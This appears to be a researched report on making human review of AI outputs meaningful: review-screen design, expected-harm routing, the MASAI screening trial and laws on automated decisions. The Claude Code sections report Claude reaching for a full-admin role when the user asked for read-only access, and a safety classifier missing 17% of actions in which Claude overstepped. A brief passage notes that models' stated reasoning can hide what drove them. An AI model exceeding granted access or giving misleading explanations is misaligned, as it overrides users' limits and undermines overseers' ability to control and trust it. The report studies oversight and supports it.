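The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with explanations caught about half as many errors as people with paragraphs. The group with explanations also rejected very few correct answers, which kept their overall score up. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, so their confidence did not indicate the difference in how many errors they caught.

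The paragraphs also lead reviewers to reject more right answers. If the same rates held in an office where 50 of every 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers with paragraphs would catch about 40 of the errors and reject about 150 right answers. Reviewers with explanations would catch about 20 errors and reject just under 20 right answers. The extra rejections are worth it if a rejection only means a second look and a missed error could lead to someone losing her home. They are harder to justify if each one delays a payment.

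This was a severe test of explanations because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. For some wrong answers, the model explained the error instead, and the researchers kept those explanations in the test. Irons and colleagues suggest that a model may do less harm if it gives the case for and against an answer.

The type of answer also mattered. For short answers, such as the location of a study, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with paragraphs, but that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This fits the distinction between checks that take little effort and checks that take a lot, since three paragraphs can confirm a place name but may not contain everything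 a summary should cover.

Irons and colleagues excluded participants who rarely opened the supporting material, so their catch rates describe people who looked at it, and many people don't. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 American adults answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after seeing an AI's reply. Half of the replies were wrong. Some replies included an explanation, some had links to three sources, and some had both.

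| AI's reply | People who agreed when it was wrong | People who agreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| With sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| With both | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations made people more likely to agree with both. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection that the sources gave against wrong answers.

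Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Clicking was voluntary, so more careful people may have clicked more often. An organisation that wants reviewers to read a source should probably put the relevant words beside the claim instead of behind a link, although neither experiment tested that change.

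The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. But AI-generated citations can misrepresent a document or refer to one that doesn't exist, as *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out. If nobody opens such a citation, it only makes the answer look better supported. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on reliance, separates cues that make checking easier from cues that add apparent authority, though some displays do both. *VArify* (2026), a paper on checking AI answers in food science, cites work by Li and colleagues in which even specialists could trust wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

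Earlier, Vered and colleagues (2023) found in two experiments that explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. The EDPS calls it a flawed assumption that explainable AI improves oversight, yet it also recommends that a system's decisions be explainable. The two positions are compatible if only some explanations help. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, draws on a Stanford analysis to argue that people benefit from explanations when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and when they have a reason to look closely.

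A model's explanation may also misdescribe how it reached its answer. Relins and Birks cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models' stated reasoning often left out the factors that had determined the output. This matters less to a reviewer checking a refund, because whether the policy allows the refund doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. It is more serious when the reviewer needs to know why a system selected someone for investigation, since a plausible reason could conceal a discriminatory one.

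### Gaps, conflicts and confidence scores

Contradictions in an AI's explanation can help reviewers catch a wrong answer, but only if they notice them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and involved only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. People still accepted most of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, which is a good reason to have software highlight the contradictions.

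Missing evidence is harder to interpret, because an empty or irrelevant search result may mean that the answer is unsupported or that the search failed. Irons and colleagues speculate that people who were shown paragraphs from an article rejected answers that the paragraphs did not let them fully verify. The software chose paragraphs by word overlap with the question and the AI's answer, so it could pick the wrong part of the article when the answer was wrong. A reviewer needs to know which records the software searched, and the screen should distinguish "no supporting document found" from "a document contradicts this".

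The case for showing a confidence score is weaker. The physician trial with traffic-light ratings did not isolate the effect of the ratings, and a score does not show the reviewer where to look. If a random sample includes a wrong output with a high score, the score gives her a reason to check it less.

General warnings can make people reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 2025 experiment with three interventions against overreliance. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. In some conditions, people became more confident after a poor decision. A display that marks the doubtful part, such as a date that differs between two records, at least gives the reviewer something to check.

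### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer, "refuse", at the top of the screen may start looking for reasons to refuse. Tversky and Kahneman described this pull towards a starting value, called *anchoring*, in 1974. The usual remedy is to show the reviewer the evidence, have her record a provisional judgement, and then show her the AI's answer. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, by behavioralengineer, recommends this order from a practitioner's experience but reports no trial of it. The essay calls it the cheapest change in one review process that the author helped redesign.

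The best recent evidence for having reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's advice is indirect. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered first and often resisted wrong advice, but there was no comparison group that saw the advice first. Recording an answer may also make people too attached to it, and some of the physicians did keep a wrong answer despite correct advice.

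The larger problem is that recording a judgement first takes time, because the reviewer has to do at least part of the task without the AI. Relins and Birks say review requires this. It might take a minute for a refund decision based on one clause and three dates, but for a 200-page file it would take as long as having no AI. For code review, behavioralengineer suggests a lighter version, in which the reviewer notes only a likely verdict, the main risk or the question that the review has to settle. Before opening the summary of a long file, she could write down the facts she would expect a good summary to include. This may help her notice omissions that source links miss, but only if she knows enough about such cases to expect the right facts. Another limit, according to *VArify*, is that such prompts encourage people to reflect but do not show them where the fault is.

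### Approving a plan or a single command

The screen also determines how much a reviewer approves at once. This may help explain why, in Anthropic's data, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands. A plan describes what the software will do, so a user can compare it with what she wanted. A command is often a small technical step whose purpose is hard to judge by itself. A developer may also face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts for commands in a day, so people plausibly read plans more closely.

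Other evidence suggests that people find the prompts tiresome. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the computer). But it gives no error rate for plans or commands.

Users rejected 3% of commands and 39% of plans, but without knowing how many of each deserved rejection, we can't conclude that they read plans more closely. A perfectly careful user would produce the same figures if those were the shares that deserved rejection, and Anthropic itself considers most of the commands safe and routine. Users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach.

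The size of the unit could explain the whole difference. Suppose users object to 3% of steps, whether they see them separately or in a plan, and reject a plan if they object to any step in it. If the objections are independent, users would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) and 3% of individual commands, even if they read both with the same care. To find out whether people check plans better, researchers would have to place known errors in both and compare the share that users catch.

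Reviewing larger units still has an advantage when many outputs depend on one judgement. If a benefit office is about to send 40 letters that apply the same reading of a new rule, a reviewer could examine that reading once, in depth, instead of 40 times. But if she gets it wrong, all 40 letters will be wrong, and her approval of the reading does not cover the facts of each case. Approving a plan has a similar limit, because a sound plan can include a dangerous command.

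### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Some screens make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action an official should consider next. According to the campaign group Privacy International, which obtained training materials for the tool, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. In August 2025, the group complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Lawyers for migrants, quoted by Privacy International, said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

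The Home Office had already described the tool differently in a freedom-of-information case, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). The department said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. It also said the tool helps to prioritise cases and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International says the training materials refer to recommendations about bail conditions and deportations.

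The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold documents, not whether officials catch wrong recommendations. Having no targets removes one source of pressure to accept, and the second step provides another chance to stop, but rejecting a recommendation at the first step still takes more work than accepting it.

Even a small difference in effort can matter to a reviewer who has to finish 20 cases an hour, which leaves three minutes for each. If she needs three minutes to write a reason for each rejection, every rejection uses up the time for another case, so she has an incentive to let minor doubts go. The direction of the effect is easy to predict, but its size at the Home Office would depend on how often officials accept wrong recommendations, which we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone.

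Reasons for rejection help the organisation correct its rules and may deter reviewers from overriding correct answers. The simplest way to keep these benefits is to ask for a reason whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the output. Requiring a paragraph for each acceptance would use up review time and encourage stock phrases. Asking the reviewer to select the fact or clause that decided the case is quicker. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 acceptances would take about five and a half hours.

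### One refund answer, shown twice

In an invented example, a customer asks for her money back after her annual plan has renewed. On the first version of the review screen, the reviewer sees her question, buttons marked "approve" and "reject", and this draft:

> We can't refund your annual plan, because you cancelled 17 days after it renewed and our refund period is 14 days.

The draft is clear, and the sum is correct if the dates are correct. The reviewer would have to open the policy and search the customer's records herself to find out that the answer is wrong. She would also have to give a written reason for rejecting the draft.

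On the second version, the draft stays hidden at first, and the screen shows:

- **Policy, clause 6.2:** a customer who asks to cancel within 14 days of renewal gets a full refund. The first request counts, whichever channel the customer uses.
- **Account:** the plan renewed on 3 March for £240. The cancellation form arrived on 20 March.
- **Unresolved conflict:** in a chat message on 12 March, the customer wrote, "Please stop my plan, I don't want another year." The form and the message give different cancellation dates.
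- **Records searched:** billing, forms and chat. The search did not cover phone calls.

The reviewer selects the date that counts and marks the refund as due or not due. Then the draft appears, with "20 March" highlighted as the date it relies on. Under clause 6.2, the chat message counts as the first request. It arrived nine days after the renewal, so the company owes the customer £240. Sending the draft and rejecting it take the same number of clicks, because the reviewer has already recorded the reason for either decision.

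The second screen can mislead the reviewer if it omits evidence. If the software had left out the chat records, the clause and the account facts would have appeared to confirm the refusal, making the wrong answer more convincing than it was as bare text. The list of records helps the reviewer notice such gaps. If there were no chat message and the customer wrote that she had cancelled by phone, the reviewer could see from the list that nobody had checked the calls.

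## How should review change as the stakes rise?

The second refund screen gives the reviewer more to read than the first, and somebody has to build the software that finds the clause and the conflicting dates. That effort may be worthwhile for a £240 refund. For a £5 voucher it would cost more than it could save, and for a £50,000 payment one reviewer with a good screen may not be enough. Most of the routing rules described so far depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, not on how much harm the error would do.

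### Weighing likelihood and harm together

A review is worth its cost when:

**chance of error × harm if wrong × chance that review prevents the harm > cost of review**

The chance that review prevents the harm is the catch rate multiplied by the correction rate. Suppose a company pays $20 for each review, and review prevents the harm from half of the errors that reach it. The company's AI system has prepared a payment to a supplier. There is a 1% chance that the account number is wrong, in which case the company loses $50,000. The system has also drafted an offer of a $20 voucher to a customer, and there is a 30% chance that she is not entitled to it.

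| | Supplier payment | Voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 1% | 30% |
| Loss if wrong | $50,000 | $20 |
| Expected loss that review prevents | $250 | $3 |
| Cost of review | $20 | $20 |
| Decision under the expected-harm rule | Review | Release |
| Decision under a 90% confidence threshold | Release | Review |

The confidence threshold makes the wrong choice both times, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

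Reviewing the voucher is never worth the cost, because a review would save only $10 on average even if the offer were certainly wrong. Reviewing the payment is worth the cost whenever the chance of error is above 0.08%. Given how many confident errors turned up in the routing experiments, few scores could establish that the risk is lower than that, so the company should review every payment of this size whatever the score. It doesn't need a precise estimate of the loss, because a review would still prevent $25 of expected loss if the true figure were $5,000.

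High stakes can also justify several reviews of one case. If each reviewer stopped half of the errors that earlier reviewers had missed, successive reviews of the payment would prevent expected losses of $250, $125, $62.50, $31.25 and $15.63, so only the first four would justify their $20 cost. That assumption is optimistic, because an error that one person misses is probably hard for the next person too, and the second reviewer may rely on the first. A deeper check may be better value. If one $60 check that includes a phone call to the supplier prevents 95% of the expected loss, its net benefit is $415, compared with $389 for the four quick reviews.

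The rule leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. Yu and colleagues include them in their river-temperature system, which treats a missed warm day as far worse than a false alarm. With a perfect reviewer, the system sends a predicted cool day for review if the chance of error is above 1%, and a predicted warm day only if it is above 33%. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, their formula implies that the first threshold rises only to about 1.2%, but that the system should never send her a predicted warm day. She would sometimes cancel a correct warning, and each of those mistakes counts as much as 33 false alarms. An organisation could therefore let one reviewer add a warning but require two to cancel one.

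Expected values also have limits, because they treat one loss of $50,000 as equal to 2,500 losses of $20, although a small charity might survive the small losses and close after the large one. The loss of a home or of someone's health is also hard to value in money. An organisation may prefer to list outcomes like these in advance and review every output that could lead to one.

### Ranking cases under a fixed budget

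When reviewers have no spare time, each review displaces another, and the organisation has to rank its cases. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by:

**risk of error × repairability × impact ÷ cost of review**

This is close to the expected-harm rule, expressed as benefit per unit of cost. But repairability is narrower than the chance of preventing harm, because it depends on whether the available evidence points to a clear correction.

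The formula was tested on 720 answers generated from 120 facts in public datasets of financial questions and scientific claims. Half contained deliberate errors, and the other half were correct and written in a matching style. With a review budget of 20%, each ranking could select 144 answers. No human reviewers took part. A wrong answer counted as repaired if the ranking selected it and a fixed rule could correct it from the data.

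| Share of wrong answers | Random order | Ranked by risk alone | Ranked by full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | 0.800 | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Still uncorrected after review | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Not reviewed, weighted by severity | – | 0.549 | 0.668 |

The 144 reviews could cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers, and both rankings came close to that limit. But ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors that a rule could correct, while the full formula selected about 102.

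The last row shows the cost. Weighted by severity, the share of error that nobody reviewed rose from 55% to 67%. A breakdown from one run explains why:

| Type of error | Assumed repairability | Assumed impact | Repairability × impact | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
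| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

The formula used most of the budget on wrong numbers and reversed directions, the errors assumed to have the lowest impact. No answer that overstated the scope of a finding reached review. Such an answer might apply a finding about one group of patients to everyone, and evidence that exposes the exaggeration may not show how far the finding does apply.

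But a reviewer who can't work out the right scope can still block the answer. Park and colleagues give credit only for correcting an answer, not for blocking or escalating it. If blocking counted in full, the two rankings would stop almost the same number of errors, but ranking by risk alone would stop 45% of the severity-weighted total, compared with 33% for the other ranking. For high-stakes output, the formula should therefore use the chance that a reviewer fixes, blocks or escalates the error.

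The repairability values are also assumptions. When Park and colleagues raised the two numbers behind each value by 0.2, the formula's advantage disappeared. When they varied the numbers at random by up to 0.3, it kept its advantage in 84% of trials. The formula does not always leave more severe errors unreviewed. In a smaller pilot with 200 answers, where a language model estimated the risks, the full formula reduced both the share of errors left uncorrected (from 0.750 to 0.720) and the severity-weighted share left unreviewed (from 0.688 to 0.643). An organisation that ranks cases this way could protect itself by reserving part of the budget for the kinds of error the formula ranks last.

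### One radiologist or two

The best test of varying review by risk comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women either to this standard procedure or to screening where an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the trial's design and early results for about 80,000 women.

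A commercial system scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the system also marked suspicious areas, which they checked after first reading the scan without the marks. The system flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

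| AI score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The expected-harm rule supports this division. Suppose a second radiologist had read all the scans that scored 1 to 7 and found as many additional cancers as the first had found. That would be one additional cancer for every 5,000 readings, or about 100 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Among scans that scored 10, a second reader who found just one additional cancer for every 20 the first had found would find one about every five and a half hours.

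In these early results, the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings. Radiologists found 244 cancers in that group and 203 in the other, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both. For the full trial, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

A count of cancers found at screening cannot show how many the radiologists missed, so the main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's limit was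 a 20% increase, or a ratio of 1.20, and the whole confidence interval is below it. This is good evidence that reducing the second readings did not cause many more missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that there were fewer. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both.

The trial tested the routing and the marks on the scans together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the benefit. One centre read all the scans, using one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. England has since begun a much larger trial of AI in screening, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches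 world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

MASAI's score estimates how likely cancer is but doesn't measure the harm of missing one. A missed cancer can be fatal whatever the score, which is a good reason to have at least one radiologist read every scan. In the early results, 36 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group (about 15%) had scores of 9 or less. Screening would have missed these cancers if no radiologist had read those scans.

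Other designs would reduce human review further. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past scans in which only those that an AI system rated high-risk would go on to a radiologist. This would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Dropping the second reading of every scan would cut reading by only half, so a 70% cut means that many scans would have no human reader. The expected-harm rule could support this design if radiologists are scarce enough, but MASAI did not test it.

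### How a case can outgrow its review

In MASAI, each scan needed one decision soon after the AI scored it. Many office cases last for weeks, and their stakes can rise after the routing rule has set how much review they get. The examples here are invented, so they show how such rules can fail but not how often.

Suppose an approval system releases any output that nobody has examined by a deadline. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer and cases arriving at random, about 2% of cases might miss the deadline when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. With the same deadline, about 14% would miss it when she is busy 90% of the time, and 37% at 95%. The real shares would be somewhat lower because each release shortens the queue, but the system still approves the most unread outputs when the reviewer is most overloaded. The difficult cases she puts aside for later are the most likely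 to go out unread.

The remedy is to hold outputs by default until a reviewer approves them, and to alert another reviewer if the first misses the deadline. Low-stakes outputs that are easy to reverse can still be released automatically.

A category fixed at intake can become wrong as the case changes. Suppose a tenant tells her housing association that her boiler is broken. The software files the case under repairs, where AI replies go out without review. Two weeks later, she writes that she has withheld her rent because of the boiler and now has a court date. She could lose her tenancy if the reply is wrong, but the case is still filed under repairs. The association should run the routing rule again whenever a new message arrives or an amount, a deadline or the proposed action changes, and once more before each reply goes out. This helps only if the rule can detect the change, and a rule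 that searches for the word "eviction" would miss a message that mentions only a "court date".

Claude Code's auto mode already checks each action that could do real damage when Claude proposes it. Anthropic reports an internal incident in which a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A check of the request alone would have missed the danger, because only the action was high-stakes.

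Small approvals can also add up. A council's AI system renews a homeless family's hotel room one night at a time, at $90 a night. If there is a 2% chance that the family is ineligible, and a review prevents half of such errors, reviewing one night costs $20 and prevents an expected loss of $0.90. But a family that is ineligible on the first night is probably still ineligible on the fortieth, when the bill reaches $3,600. A review at the start of a 40-night stay would prevent an expected loss of $36.

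By this arithmetic, the council should review the case if the likely total is above $2,000. Since it may not know on the first night how long the family will stay, it also needs a cumulative limit, which adds up linked approvals and triggers a review when the total gets too high. The limit has to apply to the family or the purpose of the spending, because a limit per booking is easy to avoid by splitting the booking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that applies a similar safeguard to commands. It treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and if Claude writes a program and then runs it, the classifier examines what the program would do.

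Escalation fails when the senior person has less time for each case than the reviewer who passed it on. Suppose a reviewer has 15 minutes for each case and sends the riskiest ones to a director, who has an hour a day for them. If each needs 20 minutes, the director can decide three a day. If nine arrive and the director has to decide them all that day, each gets less than seven minutes, which is under half the time the reviewer had.

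To prevent this, the organisation has to reserve senior time in advance. If reviewers escalate 4% of 200 daily cases and each needs 20 minutes, that is 160 minutes a day, plus some slack because queues grow quickly when specialists are fully busy. Cases beyond that should wait or go to another qualified person. The Swedish screening programme does something similar with its consensus meetings, where two radiologists re-examine a doubtful scan and decide together. It also helps to have a specialist examine the case and write the recommendation, so that the director needs only a few minutes to decide whether to accept it.

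### Exemptions that last too long

A standing exemption removes review from cases that nobody has seen yet. Claude Code lets users create *allow-rules*, which let matching commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one such rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says 5% have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so these rules also allow almost anything.

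Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Even if they are shares of only those with rules, almost a quarter of all active users have effectively exempted every command. Also, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

These figures count exemptions and do not measure harm. Some of the sessions may run in isolated environments where a bad command can do little damage. But a rule made for a harmless task can stay in force for a dangerous one. A developer who allows Python in order to run some tests may be working on a live customer database a month later under the same rule, with nothing to prompt her to reconsider a risk she accepted when the stakes were low.

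An exemption should therefore expire, for example after 30 days, and cover only a stated kind of work up to a stated level of harm. Renewal could become another automatic click, so the renewal screen should show how often the person used the exemption and the most serious action it allowed.

Auto mode similarly suspends exemptions broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. The broad exemptions apply again when the user switches to another mode.

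Even an informal approval can work like a standing exemption. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. For example, the user might have approved a similar action earlier, or asked Claude to "clean up" a pull request, which does not clearly permit overwriting the project's history. Human reviewers could make the same mistake with an email in which a manager once wrote "fine by me". An approval record should state which action it covers and within what limit.

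### When an automatic check hands over to a person

When the auto-mode classifier blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If nobody is available to ask, the process stops, which is another form of hold by default.

This fallback prompts a person after three blocks, whatever the stakes, so a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows does not count toward it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though most of its testers approved a dangerous command. Those testers were in the middle of a long series of safe commands. A person prompted after three blocks has more reason to be suspicious and might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

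A fallback to human review also needs enough reviewers. In MASAI's early results, the AI failed to score 306 scans, or 0.8%, and the protocol sent these to the standard reading by two radiologists. A screening programme can absorb that number. Yu and colleagues' fallback required far more review. If a day's measurements differed too much from the training data, their system treated the chance of error as at least 50%, which was enough to send the day to a reviewer if an error would cost more than twice as much as a review. When they applied the system to ten other river stations, it flagged every day. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but this calculation assumed a perfect reviewer with unlimited time.

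An office that normally reviews 20% of its outputs would need five times the reviewer hours if its routing system failed and every output went to a person. It should decide beforehand which streams of output would stop, which would go to review and which could continue unchecked. The routing scores would be missing or unreliable, so that decision has to depend mainly on the stakes of each stream.

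### When holding a case does harm

Most of these remedies involve holding cases, and people can suffer while they wait. The delay affects every case in the queue, including those in which the AI was right. The harm from waiting therefore belongs on the cost side of the rule:

**expected harm that review prevents > cost of review + harm from the delay**

Suppose an office holds 1,000 payments for review, of which 3% are wrong, and each error would cost $3,000. If review prevents half of this harm, it saves $45,000 for $20,000 of staff time. But if the wait costs each recipient $40 in late fees, the total cost rises to $60,000, and the office would do better to release the payments unreviewed. If faster review cuts the fees to $10 each, the total cost falls to $30,000 and review is worthwhile again. Reserving reviewer time therefore has a second benefit, because it shortens the hold.

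The effect of a hold also depends on what the AI has proposed. Holding a proposal to stop a benefit keeps the money coming, while holding an emergency payment leaves the claimant with nothing. The default should be whichever outcome is easier to correct later. An office can often recover a week's overpayment, or decide to write it off, but it cannot undo a week without food. It could pay the first $100 of an $800 emergency claim at once and hold only the rest for review, which limits both kinds of harm.

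Anthropic faced a similar choice when it designed its classifier. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 actions that went too far. Adding a slower second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic chose the two-stage version. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, using the first stage alone would wrongly block about 780 more ordinary actions for each additional dangerous action it stopped. If each wrongful block cost $1 in lost time, stopping that additional action would cost about $780, which is too much to protect files in a scratch folder but well worth it to protect a company's only copy of its customer records.

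## What do laws and regulators accept as real review?

Anthropic could decide how many harmless actions to block to stop a dangerous one. An employer that fires staff or an insurer that refuses to pay for treatment often has less freedom, because the law may require a person to review the case. These laws differ in which cases a person must review, what the review must involve and who has to prove that the review took place.

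### When does a person count as having decided?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

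The word "solely" in Article 22 is difficult to interpret. If any human involvement were enough, an organisation could escape the article by having a clerk click "approve". According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay on a new California law, the researcher Ben Wagner named this arrangement *quasi-automation* in 2019.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that the German agency SCHUFA calculated and lenders used to decide whether to lend. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank employee's signature therefore doesn't prove that a person made the decision. The court did not specify how much other evidence a lender must weigh before it stops drawing strongly on the score.

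The largest recent penalty also doesn't establish what a reviewer has to do, because the case involved no reviewer. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that, between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about these decisions. The French regulator, CNIL, received the original complaint, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding against Uber to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and says that people now take part in these decisions, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026).

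In an earlier Dutch case, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had been involved in deactivating drivers for alleged fraud. The court found in 2023 that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic. The GDPR supports placing the burden of proof on Uber, because Article 5 requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Under draft guidance that the Dutch data protection authority published in March 2025, reviewers need real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case warrants it, according to PPC Land.

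Britain has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now automate significant decisions in most cases, if it informs the person, lets them respond and provides human review afterwards if they ask for it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and the government can make regulations that say what counts as meaningful. The European Commission has also proposed rewriting the EU's Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify.

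### What the reviewer must have

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

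An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Yorke notes that the providers of many Annex III systems assess their own compliance, although an authority can ask them to demonstrate it.

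The Act names competence and authority but sets no minimum time for a review. Britain's regulator, the ICO, goes further in its audit guidance, *Human review*. It expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, and to make them independent enough to influence senior managers. It also expects a log of overrides with reasons, and a way to reverse the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer. Because this is guidance, an organisation that ignores part of it has not necessarily broken the law.

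The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed into law in May 2026, defines meaningful human review in more detail. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available, relevant primary evidence, so reading only an AI summary of a case file would not be enough. In addition, the reviewer must not "default to the system output" and must have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

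The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules under the Act in November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that AI "may not assist" in this review, and that the company must confirm a request within 10 days and finish within 45. The ban keeps AI from steering the reviewer, but it also rules out the easy partial checks that source links make possible. An August draft, summarised by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, required expertise in proportion to the possible harm and asked companies, where feasible, to choose a reviewer other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate.

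California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to SmarterArticles. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. This reverses the usual default, under which the output stands unless the reviewer finds a fault.

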